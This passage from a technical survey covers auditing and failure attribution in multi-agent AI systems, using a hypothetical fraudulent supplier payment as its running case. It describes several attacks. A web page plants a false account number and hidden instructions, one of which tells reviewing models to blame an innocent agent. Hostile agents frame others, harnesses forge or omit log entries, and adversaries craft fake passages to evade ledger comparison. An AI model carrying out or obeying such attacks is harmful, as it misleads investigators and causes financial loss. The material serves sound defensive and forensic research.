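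A harness can also lose content without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains a setting it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records. The missing calls affected 19 runs, but each record still looked complete.

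Such gaps were less common elsewhere. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 had missing or mislabelled entries that would mislead someone reading them, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent. The affected records looked no different from the others. If the Reader's harness had the same fault, its log could omit an attempt to check the new account number, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the Reader never tried.

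### What an auditor needs from a log

Even an honest log may lack the details an investigation needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five dimensions an audit must cover to reach a defensible verdict.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | A gap that would block the Norvik audit |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that the Reader fetched a page, but not the text it got back |
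| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits a first payment attempt that the system blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | A person must approve new account numbers, but the log has no field for approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log shows the Payer's transfer, but not whose recommendation led to it |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Any employee with access to the database can edit the log |

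Besides "complied" and "violated", the framework allows the verdict "undecidable" when the record is not enough to settle the question. If a rule depends on a detail that none of the relevant entries contain, the verdict is undecidable, however many other events the log holds. Nian and colleagues prove this formally, though it follows almost directly from their definitions. The manufacturer therefore has to decide which details to record before it knows what will go wrong.

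A missing entry is also ambiguous. If the log contains no approval, either nobody approved the new account or the harness didn't record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but they leave the problem open. Lamport and colleagues similarly suggested that their generals could be required either to pass on an order or to report that they would not. A payment system could require an entry such as "no approval requested", so that a missing entry would count as a fault.

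Nian and colleagues define four levels of evidence integrity. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries without detection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, which links the entries by their fingerprints. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let outsiders check the record without relying on the system that produced it.

These levels measure how well a record is protected after it is written. The false aider records met level 2 because they had a hash chain, and they would have met level 3 if the harness had signed them. Dai and colleagues use a stricter scale. A record with a single writer gets no higher than rung 1, even if the writer adds its own hash chain. Rung 2 requires a second writer outside the harness and a comparison of the two accounts. Rung 3 also requires that an outside party hold the latest fingerprint, and rung 4 requires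 a ledger that several parties keep. Of the 16 frameworks, 14 were on rung 0 and two on rung 1.

Which scale is more useful depends on the suspect. Signatures and hash chains would help against someone who edits the Norvik log after the complaint, but not against an employee who controls the Summariser's harness and can make it write false entries during the run. Signing the log after the complaint would help even less because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a late signature can't reveal changes made before it.

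In tests that Nian and colleagues report, a tool that checks each action before it runs and signs the record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so delay doesn't explain why records are so weak. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from tools they built and that they haven't yet fully audited one system. Their scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, but this is only indirect evidence about the quality of the logs.

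### Whether careful reading is enough

If the record has no outside check, an investigator might try to find problems by reading it closely. Dai and colleagues tested this with 140 records from five harnesses working on 14 programming tasks. Three models read the records along with the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end, both of which came from outside the harness. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the software fault in 91 per cent of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74 per cent. When the models read only the final code, none exceeded 17 per cent.

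The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each had to quote the passages it relied on and label those that rested on more than the agent's own words. The researchers then used a mechanical rule to determine who had written each passage. Claude gave this label to 87 per cent of its quotations, while the rule supported it for 69 per cent. Gemini's figures were 96 and 41 per cent, and DeepSeek's were 94 and 48. The rule was lenient, since it accepted any tool output that the harness had saved. Only 16 to 22 per cent of the quotations came from the two outside items. A model that reads the Norvik logs could therefore name the right agent but misjudge how strong the case is.

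Next, the team altered 115 records in one place each, by removing, changing or adding a passage. Readers saw one version at a time and had to decide whether anyone had altered it.

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

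Gemini caught the most alterations, but only because it flagged so many records, including two in five of the unaltered ones. Claude was the most useful model, but it missed half of the alterations. The team had made the changes hard to notice, revising its method until Claude could pick out the altered version only 57.5 per cent of the time when shown both versions. Cruder tampering might be easier to catch, although Claude found larger changes no easier to detect than smaller ones.

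The team also gave Claude and DeepSeek the earlier false aider records, along with honest ones, and asked whether each was a faithful account. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek suspected 8 of 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell the two groups apart. More capable models may find more inconsistencies, but a clean omission may not leave any.

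Both models did better with the invented paragraph about passing tests. Claude flagged it in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14. An investigator who asks a model to summarise the Norvik logs may get the false entries back as facts, even if the model would have flagged them if asked about them.

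### Comparing two accounts of the same run

Dai and colleagues then added a separate ledger that the harness couldn't edit. Whatever a harness puts in its own log, it has to call the model and act on files and programs. The team placed recorders outside the harness at both points to produce the ledger. One logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged the programs that ran and the files that changed.

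A program compares this ledger with the harness's record piece by piece. A piece is one passage of model text, the contents of one tool call or one tool output. The comparison runs in both directions:

- If the ledger contains a piece that the record lacks, the harness left something out.
- If the record contains a piece that the ledger lacks, the harness invented or changed something.

A short list of exceptions covers text that a harness can legitimately write itself, such as a note that it didn't carry out an action. On the 28 false aider records, the comparison found every missing reply and every invented paragraph. For example, the paragraph about passing tests had no match because the ledger ended with the model's last reply.

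The first test on unfamiliar records was less clear. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions the team had named beforehand. After the team read the records and added exceptions, it flagged one unaltered record. Because the team tuned the method to these records, it might do worse on the next set.

The team therefore fixed every rule in advance and carried out 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses. This time the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, including all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing content in 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those tool calls. A record compared with the ledger of a different run always failed, which shows that the rules were strict enough to flag mismatches.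 In later runs on two more harnesses, the same rules caught 52 of 56 alterations.

To test the comparison against an attacker who knew its rules, the team gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add a false passage to each of 100 records. The comparison caught all 65 passages with new wording but missed all 35 that reused a genuine passage from the same record. The team then changed the rule so that each piece in the ledger could match only one entry, except for repeated tool outputs. Both the problem and the repair are similar to those Lamport and colleagues described for copied signatures. The repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, though it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

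The ledger can record a false result if the harness misleads the model. In 14 runs, the team made a harness replace the output of any failed test with a passing one before the model saw it. The model's traffic and the harness's record then agreed on the false result. In the two runs where the fault remained, Claude correctly judged from the record alone that the agent hadn't fixed it, but changed to the wrong answer both times when it also had the ledger. The recorder on the program side still detected the deception because it had logged the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. It flagged all 11 runs that had a failed test to disguise, and none of 14 honest runs.

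In the Norvik case, an exit code would show only that the download had worked, even if the Reader's harness had changed 0932 to 7715 before the model read the page. To detect the change, the investigator would need a copy of the page as it arrived, from a recorder outside the harness. The comparison in the 84-run test missed two alterations, one of them in the last tool output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model. The bank's confirmation to the Payer could be such an output.

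The second writer must also be independent of the suspect. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator who keeps the ledger is honest, because an operator could rewrite it. As a check, they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about 73 per cent of the calls.

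All these tests involved single coding agents, one operator and tasks of at most seven minutes, whereas the Norvik payment involved four agents and two companies. The manufacturer could put recorders around its own three agents but not around the Analyst, which the other company runs. If both companies keep logs, every message between them is recorded twice, and an outsider can see where the records disagree. But suppose the manufacturer logged sending 0932, the other company logged receiving 7715, and nobody signed the message. The companies then have the same kind of dispute as the Reader and the Summariser, and the outsider can't tell which log is wrong.

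## Finding the responsible step in a log assumed to be true

Even if everyone involved in the Norvik payment hands over a complete and honest log, the investigator still has to find the responsible step. This is manageable when four agents act once each, but some runs have more than 100 steps, and several of those may contain mistakes. Researchers who study failure attribution try to automate the search, usually by having a language model read the log.

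### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues, who defined the deciding step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, also built Who&When, the first benchmark for finding it. Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of these systems, one for each question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web and read files. Its logs have up to 130 steps.

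Three experts divided up the logs. For each log, they named the responsible agent and step, gave a reason and noted whether they were sure. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's labels. This took about 84 hours, and each expert was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The labels are the experts' judgements of what a correction would have changed, since nobody reran the systems to check.

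The researchers then had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, read the logs in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Search by halves:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then halves that part again until one step remains.

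Reading the whole log at once named the right agent most often, at 53.5 per cent, and going step by step named the right step most often, at 14.2 per cent. Each figure averages four results, from the generated systems and Magentic-One, each with and without the correct answer to the question. On the same average, a random guess would find the agent 20.6 per cent of the time and the step 11.6 per cent. The model was therefore well above chance at finding the agent but hardly better than chance at finding the step. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost no steps.

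The methods were more useful for groups of failures. Across the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the most deciding errors. An operator with a hundred failed payments could therefore learn which agent to repair first, even if many of the individual verdicts were wrong, but the manufacturer can't use the methods this way because it has only one disputed payment.

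### Rerunning the task with one step corrected

A judge that only reads the log has to guess what a correction would have changed. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests corrections by running them. A model that has the log, any error messages and the correct answer proposes a small change to the first step, without revealing the answer, and the system continues from there. If the system still fails, the model corrects the next step of the original run, and so on until a correction leads to success. *AgenTracer* labels that step as the responsible one. The team also introduced errors into single steps of successful runs and kept the cases where the task then failed.

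This produced more than 2,000 labelled logs for training AgenTracer-8B, a small model that identifies the responsible agent and step from a log alone. In one example, agents misidentified the region where a company had its highest infant formula sales. Without this training, the same model attributed the mistake to a programming error at step 6. AgenTracer-8B correctly identified step 2, where the web agent had fetched a file with the wrong date.

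For the honest mix-up, the manufacturer could change the Analyst's 7715 to 0932 and check that a Payer with no access to real money would pay the right account. But trying the steps in order could give the wrong answer. If the manufacturer slightly reworded the Reader's message, the Analyst would run again and might not confuse the two suppliers this time. The payment would then succeed, and the procedure would wrongly label the Reader's step as the deciding one. Running each test several times, with and without the correction, would reduce this risk. The manufacturer would also need the other company's help to rerun the Analyst.

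### Comparing repeated runs

FAMAS, a method from Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, corrects nothing. It runs the whole task another 20 times and looks for actions that occur mainly in failed runs, much as programmers look for code that runs mainly in failed tests. A language model first turns each log into a list of entries, each with an agent, an action and a result, and groups entries that mean the same thing. The basic score for an entry is

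$$K=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n_{cf}}{n_{cf}+n_{uf}}+\frac{n_{cf}}{n_{cf}+n_{cs}}\right)$$

where $n_{cf}$ is the number of failed runs that contain the entry, $n_{uf}$ the number of failed runs that don't, and $n_{cs}$ the number of successful runs that contain it. The first fraction is the share of failed runs with the entry, and the second is the share of runs with the entry that failed. FAMAS then adjusts the score for how each agent usually behaves:

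$$S=\alpha K(1+\beta)(1+\gamma)$$

Here $\beta$ is the entry's share of everything the agent did across all runs, and $\gamma$ is the share of the agent's runs in which the entry appears. The factor $\alpha$ rises above 1 when an action repeats within the failed run. FAMAS also gives repeated actions less weight in $K$, but no action repeats in the example below.

Suppose the manufacturer reruns the task that led to the honest mix-up 20 times with real payments switched off, and the Analyst confuses the two suppliers in six of those runs. Including the original run, that makes seven failed runs and 14 successful ones. Each agent acts once per run.

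| Entry in the original run | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | Basic score $K$ | Full score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Reader passes on 0932 | 7 | 14 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| The Summariser repeats 0932 | 7 | 14 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| The Analyst writes 7715 | 7 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| The Payer pays 7715 | 7 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.78 |

The basic score ties the Analyst with the Payer, because the Payer pays 7715 exactly when the Analyst recommends it. Choosing the earlier of the two gives the right answer. The full score ranks the Reader and the Summariser highest, although neither made a mistake, because $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are highest for things an agent does every time. The adjustments raised accuracy in identifying the responsible action from 21.2 to 29.4 per cent on Who&When, where agents do many different things, but they could lower it in a short chain of specialised agents.

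Neither score identifies the fraudster's page. While the page is online, every rerun picks up 7715 from it and fails, so all the entries get the same score. If the fraudster has taken the page down and the reruns succeed, the four entries containing 7715 still tie, though the earliest of them belongs to the Reader, the entry agent. The method works only if something varies between runs, and a planted page may stay the same. It also takes about 105 minutes per failure on average, and someone has to know which runs succeeded.

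### Graphs of which step relied on which

A log lists steps in order, but an agent may rely on something from much earlier. DCFA, a method from Wang and colleagues, first has a model list the apparent errors in a log and draw arrows between steps. An arrow means that the earlier step was necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model uses this graph to make a first guess at the deciding step.

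DCFA then checks the steps connected to that guess. A model writes a corrected version of the log and predicts the outcome if only the first $i$ steps had been corrected. If $S_i$ measures how closely that outcome matches the correct answer, the gain from correcting step $i$ is

$$\Delta S_i=S_i-S_{i-1}$$

The search follows the arrows in both directions towards the steps with the largest gains, and a model then chooses among the steps the search has collected. The method doesn't rerun the agents, so the result depends on how well the model predicts what they would have done.

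In one of the Who&When logs, three agents had to find a missing character in a computer program. The web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. DCFA correctly chose step 12 as the responsible step, but someone tracing the bad information to its origin would want step 8.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to what tracing needs. Its method checks selected handovers for whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, introduced an error, or passed on or repaired an existing one, which is much the same as separating an origin from a carrier. Adding these checks raised accuracy in identifying the responsible step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of logs where this was tested, while the arrows alone gave mixed results. However, BLADE counts accepting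 unverified information as a new error. If the Summariser should have questioned the changed bank details, the method could flag the Summariser even though the Reader took in the false number.

### Where the scores stand

EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, has the highest step scores on Who&When among methods that aren't given the correct answer. It traces the visible failure backwards through a graph, searches separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress, and then compares up to four candidate steps. The table compares its accuracy with that of the earlier methods.

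| Method | Information besides the task and log | Magentic-One: agent / step | Generated systems: agent / step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 12.0% / 4.2% | 29.1% / 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, all at once | None | 53.4% / 3.5% | 51.1% / 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | None | 32.8% / 8.8% | 26.0% / 15.3% |
| AgenTracer-8B | None | 63.8% / 20.7% | 63.7% / 37.3% |
| EMFA | None | 74.1% / 32.8% | 66.7% / 50.0% |
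| FAMAS | 20 reruns and their outcomes | 62.1% / 41.4% | 55.6% / 23.8% |
| DCFA, average of six models | The correct answer | not reported / 20.7% | not reported / 44.8% |

Only the rows marked "None" are directly comparable, and small differences between them are weak evidence that one method is better. EMFA found the responsible step in only two more of the 58 Magentic-One logs than the previous best method. FAMAS has the highest step score on those logs, but its task is easier because it names a kind of action, which may occur at several steps. DCFA reached 53.2 per cent on the generated systems with its best model, DeepSeek-R1, but it was given the correct answer.

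Accuracy also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, binary search found the responsible step in 13.5 per cent of all 184 logs, or 18.6 per cent when the model was given the correct answer. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports 33.7 per cent for the same method with Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model. EMFA scored highest with GPT-4o and lower with three newer open-weight models. Most published scores come from models that are one or two years old, so the best current models might do better.

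TraceElephant, a benchmark from Chen and colleagues, shows how much the contents of the log matter. It has 220 failed runs from three systems and records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. An agent that could search these logs identified the responsible agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the responsible step in 30.3 per cent. Rerunning the system from the suspected steps raised the step score to 33.3 per cent. When the searching agent wasn't given the task's correct answer, the step score was 26.1 per cent without reruns and 27.6 per cent with them. These figures can't be compared with the Who&When scores, because the logs differ and TraceElephant's labels mark the step at which failure became unavoidable rather than the earliest step where a fix would have prevented it.

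When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the system descriptions from TraceElephant, accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66 to 54 per cent, and accuracy in identifying the responsible step fell from 30 to 17 per cent. They also judged that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from the outputs alone. A log of outputs would show that the Analyst wrote 7715, but not whether its input included another supplier's file.

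Early mistakes were the hardest to find, at least in Magentic-One. The method found 8 per cent of the deciding steps that came early in a run and 52 per cent of those that came late. This is a problem for tracing, because an agent like the Reader takes in outside content near the start.

When the log is accurate, the best methods identify the right agent in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases and the right step in a third to a half. These results could help an investigator decide where to look first, but they are too unreliable to settle which company should bear the loss.

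### From failures to attacks

These scores mostly measure how well a method finds honest mistakes. Some newer collections, including the damaged runs behind AgenTracer, contain planted faults. *POIROT* (2026) adds BLAME, a benchmark with faults planted in systems for clinical rehabilitation and financial trading. It allows several faults at once and counts an answer as correct only if it identifies all the faulty agents and no others. But unlike a planted fault, an attacker can adapt to the investigator's methods.

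The benchmarks also test whether a method finds the deciding step, which may not be where an attack entered, as with the fraudster's page. EMFA's graph marks where an error began to spread, which could help with tracing, but Who&When doesn't test whether that mark is right.

An attack can cause harm without making the task fail. Suppose hidden text on the page makes the Payer send the manufacturer's supplier list to a stranger, and the Payer also pays invoice 4471 correctly. The task has succeeded, so neither definition of the deciding step applies. Du and Chen avoid this problem by letting the operator declare any recorded outcome as the harm, such as the list leaving the company, but somebody still has to notice the leak before the search can begin.

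An attacker can also write text to mislead whoever reads the log later. Ge and colleagues describe a failure caused by a badly worded web search, which the model judge blamed on a later step that contained the words "Error" and "file not found". Nobody had planted those words, but an attacker could add similar ones to an innocent agent's input. The fraudster could also add an instruction to the page telling any model that reviews the payment to blame the Analyst. An accurate log would preserve that instruction exactly, and the judge would read it along with everything else.

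Du and Chen tested hostile agents in a simulated factory where software agents command robots, with accidents modelled on public records. Their method, Audita, removes or changes recorded actions and reruns the incident to test whether the harm still occurs. It counts an agent as culpable only if the agent's conduct contributed to the harm and broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance.

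In one attack, a hostile agent gave a harmful command only if a particular innocent agent had sent a message, and otherwise behaved normally. The harm would not have occurred without that message, so the innocent agent was one of its causes. Across 600 incidents, this attack and a related one always made an innocent agent a full cause of the harm, and every log entry was genuine. A dishonest Summariser could do the same by inserting 7715 only when the Reader's message mentions a due date. An investigator who reran the task without the date would see the payment succeed and might suspect the Reader.

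Audita found none of the 600 victims culpable, because none had broken a duty, and it identified the attacker each time. But its verdict depends heavily on how the operator writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. Their accident tests were also simulated, and the correct verdicts used the same idea of duty as Audita, which favours Audita. On Who&When, where it couldn't rerun anything, Audita named the right agent in 40.8 per cent of logs, slightly less often than the simple model judges.

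Forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record caused the method to blame an innocent agent in all 450 trials. When the records were signed, the method rejected the forgeries and its conclusions didn't change. Most attribution methods have no such check and assume the log is true, even though language models that read logs often miss altered records.

Du and Chen also gave model judges 300 accidents in which nobody was at fault. The judges named a culprit every time, although the prompt allowed them to answer "none". Du and Chen used Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, and newer models may answer "none" more often. Before relying on a model's verdict about the Norvik payment, the manufacturer could test the model on payments that went wrong through no agent's fault.

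## Following influence through paraphrase, decisions and memory

A complete and accurate log of the Norvik payment shows who sent each message, but not which message caused the harm. Before sending the money, the Payer read the Analyst's recommendation, the invoice, its own instructions and a note in shared memory about earlier payments to Norvik. A language model processes these inputs together and keeps no record of which parts affected its answer. Any of the four could have led the Payer to pay the account ending in 7715.

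In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues therefore separate the texts a step used from those it depended on. An agent may read ten documents and depend on only one. The harness supplies the texts, so it can log which ones a step used. Dependence concerns what the agent would have done without a text, so an investigator has to infer it, for example by changing the input and rerunning the step.

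### Taint tracking and why models break it

Taint tracking means labelling data from untrusted sources and following the label to the actions it affects. In ordinary software, each operation has known inputs and outputs. If a program copies text from a web form into a variable, joins it to another string and sends the result to a database, the tracker copies the label each time. A source is a point where untrusted data enters the program, and a sink is an operation that could do harm, such as a payment. When labelled data reaches a sink, the tracker raises an alarm or stops the program.

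A language model has no such operations to trace. The Summariser reads a page and writes a new sentence, and no rule connects each word it writes to the words it read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes following labels through a model as an open problem and concludes that, for now, one can only assume that the output carries the labels of everything in the input.

Under that rule, everything soon has a label. If each label names a source, then by the time the Payer acts, its input carries labels for the web page, the manufacturer's cash position, the Analyst's supplier files, the invoice and the memory note. A legitimate payment would carry much the same labels, so they don't help the investigator narrow the search.

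The opposite rule labels only words that the model copied. It would catch 7715, which passes through the chain unchanged. But suppose the page also warns of a surcharge on late payments, the Summariser reduces the warning to "urgent", and the Payer skips its usual phone call to the supplier. The rule would miss the warning's effect on the payment, because none of the warning's words reached the Payer.

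*GIF* (2026) proposes a compromise in which each label has a strength. It slightly changes the model's internal representation of each part of the input and measures how far the probabilities of the output shift. The manufacturer could do this only for models whose internals it can access, which probably wouldn't include the Analyst's.

### FIDES and the cost of labelling everything

FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, uses the cautious rule. It labels each piece of data as trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and any mixture of the two is untrusted:

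$$T\sqcup T=T,\qquad T\sqcup U=U$$

Before a tool call that could have consequences, FIDES checks the labels against a policy and blocks the call if they break it.

This rule blocks a lot of legitimate work when applied to an ordinary agent. The team tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and workplace chat tasks. With no attack under way, an agent running GPT-4o completed 98.8 per cent of the banking tasks without policy checks and 37.5 per cent with them. The checks cut its success rate on the chat tasks from 93.3 to 20.0 per cent.

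FIDES recovers some of this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. If the task requires a summary, a second model with no access to tools reads the text and puts its answer in another variable. The second model can also give a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. With the checks on, FIDES completed 52.5 per cent of the banking tasks and 47.6 per cent of the chat tasks, and the team judged that none of the attacks had succeeded.

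FIDES could have stopped the Norvik payment under a policy requiring account numbers to come from a trusted source, but the same policy would stop the payment if Norvik had really changed banks. Like CaMeL, another system that prevents attacks by design, FIDES is built to block unsafe actions. The manufacturer would learn from a blocked payment only that untrusted data was involved.

The formal guarantee for FIDES also covers only direct flows of data, not what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of which tools to call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that tracking that ignores such choices is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they usually are for a language model.

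### Three ways for influence to travel

NeuroTaint (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) works on the log after the run has finished. The paper, *Ghost in the Agent*, distinguishes three kinds of flow from a source to a sink.

| Kind of flow | What the final action contains | Norvik example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit content | Content from the source, perhaps reworded | The payment order contains the page's 7715 |
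| Influence on a decision | Nothing from the source | The surcharge warning makes the Payer skip its phone call |
| Reuse from memory | Either, but in a later session | The Reader saves 7715 on Monday, and the Payer uses it for another invoice on Thursday |

To trace them, NeuroTaint needs a list of sources and sinks. The manufacturer would list fetching a web page and reading memory as sources, and sending money as a sink. NeuroTaint then builds a provenance graph with one node for each tool call. When the Reader fetches the page, NeuroTaint gives the text a label that identifies this call, and the graph carries the label forward to later calls.

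If the Reader saves the account number to memory, NeuroTaint stores the label with the note. When the Payer reads the note on Thursday, the label comes back with it, although no agent has opened the page that day. Reading the note doesn't raise an alarm. When the Payer sends money, NeuroTaint examines every source with a path to that payment. Like NeuroTaint, *SPA* (2026), a defence that checks the steps in an agent's plan against security policies, keeps labels with stored data.

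It looks first for content from the source, using four tests in order and stopping at the first match:

1. **Marker.** NeuroTaint adds a random code to the page when the Reader fetches it, and looks for the code in the payment order. The Summariser would probably have dropped it.
2. **Shared text.** It finds the longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A score of 0.15 or more normally counts as a match.
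3. **Similar meaning.** A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, and NeuroTaint measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The usual threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 for text from memory.
4. **Similar passages.** It repeats the third test on short pieces of the page, because a planted sentence can get lost in a long document.

The second test gives the account number 7715 a perfect score of 4/4 for the fraudster's page. But if NeuroTaint compares single characters, it would also link the payment to the page in the history where the employee swapped the numbers. That page contains invoice number 4471 and account 0932, but not 7715. The 7 and the 1 in 4471 appear in the same order in 7715, so the score would be at least 2/4, well above 0.15. For account numbers, the investigator should require the whole number to match.

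If none of the four tests finds a match, NeuroTaint runs a removal test. It copies the history and replaces the page's text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found". A language model then compares the two histories and predicts whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, NeuroTaint reports that the page influenced the decision. This test could detect the effect of the surcharge warning. But if the page also contained 7715, NeuroTaint would stop after matching the account number and miss the warning's influence.

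A successful trace leads to the call that fetched the page. This identifies the page as the external source and the Reader as the entry agent, but it doesn't identify the author. The trace requires a log from every agent on the path, so the other company would have to share the Analyst's log or pass the labels on with its recommendation.

### How NeuroTaint compares with FIDES

Cai and colleagues tested both systems on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content is supposed to reach or influence a sink in 200 of the 400 scenarios but not in the other 200, though many of those also contain a source and a sink. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and each scenario's result was the majority outcome of five runs.

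NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged scenarios that contained a flow) and recall $R$ (the share of flows that the tool flagged):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

FIDES scored 0.522. A tool that simply flagged all 400 scenarios would score 0.667.

| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied or nearly copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
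| Content reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Reuse across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other real flows | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow, but source and action share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow, other | 186 | 2 | 97 |

NeuroTaint raised only 16 false alarms, but 14 of them came from the 14 scenarios where an unrelated source covered the same topic as the action. Almost every text in the payment chain is about Norvik and its invoice, so the manufacturer should expect far more false alarms than the overall score suggests.

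Cai and colleagues also raised the similarity threshold from the usual 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If these policies applied to the scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, the higher threshold gave NeuroTaint a hint about the right answer. An investigator wouldn't know in advance which threshold to choose.

The comparison is also unfair to FIDES. The TaintBench scenarios follow the kinds of evidence that NeuroTaint looks for. They also test whether content actually flowed to the sink, whereas FIDES determines whether an action is safe to allow. In this comparison, FIDES treated a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow. This caused most of its false alarms, but such caution is reasonable in a system meant to block attacks.

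On four frameworks, FIDES flagged none of the 80 scenarios, which looks more like an integration problem than a weakness of the method. Without those four, its F1 score rises to 0.58, while NeuroTaint's stays at 0.93. The systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two benchmarks that other researchers built. But those benchmarks label unsafe actions, so they can't show which system traces content better.

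The results on reuse are more convincing. The version of FIDES tested could not carry labels from one session to the next, and it found 5 of 30 flows across sessions or agents. NeuroTaint, which stores its labels, found 28.

The audit added little overhead, with an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of the run and about 457 tokens for each removal-test query. Results with stronger agents are harder to interpret. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 54.7 per cent of the labelled flows, but the model seems to have refused some attacks before they reached the sink, so some of the flows counted as missed may never have happened.

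### Joining messages to operating-system events

Agents can influence one another without exchanging a message. If the Summariser saves a list of account numbers to a file and the Payer's software later reads it, a record of messages may show no connection between the two agents.

*Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, a conference poster by Wei, Shen and colleagues, presents MAScope, which adds a second record to catch this. The first record covers the agents' messages and tool calls. The second comes from the operating system and covers the programs that ran, the files they read or changed and the network connections they made. MAScope matches the two records by time and by shared identifiers, such as file paths and process numbers. It writes every event as $(s,r,o,t)$, meaning that subject $s$ performed operation $r$ on object $o$ at time $t$. Together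 these events form one graph.

MAScope then checks the history of each file and network connection against three rules. Actions should fit the user's request, confidential data shouldn't reach unauthorised destinations, and agents should keep to their roles.

In the poster's example, a web agent downloads a configuration document, a code agent uses it to update a script, and a third agent runs the script. Each step looks normal, but the script now contains code that reads the user's secret login keys and sends them to an outside server. The combined graph connects the download to the changed script and the script to the leak.

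This is the only case Wei and colleagues present. They don't report detection rates, false alarm rates or overhead, which they leave for future work. Matching events by time also doesn't prove influence, because one event can follow another without depending on it. A file that one agent wrote and another read is better evidence, but the Payer may have read the file and ignored it.

### Testing influence by removing a source

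One way to find out whether the Payer relied on a text is to take the text away. If $C$ is everything in the agent's input, $X$ is one source and $Y$ is the action, the influence of $X$ is

$$\Delta_X=\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)$$

Here $C\setminus X$ means the input without $X$. If removing the page lowers the chance of a payment to 7715 from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is about 2.2. If the chance stays the same, the score is 0. Scoring every source takes one calculation with the full input and another for each source, as *AttriBoT* (2024) notes.

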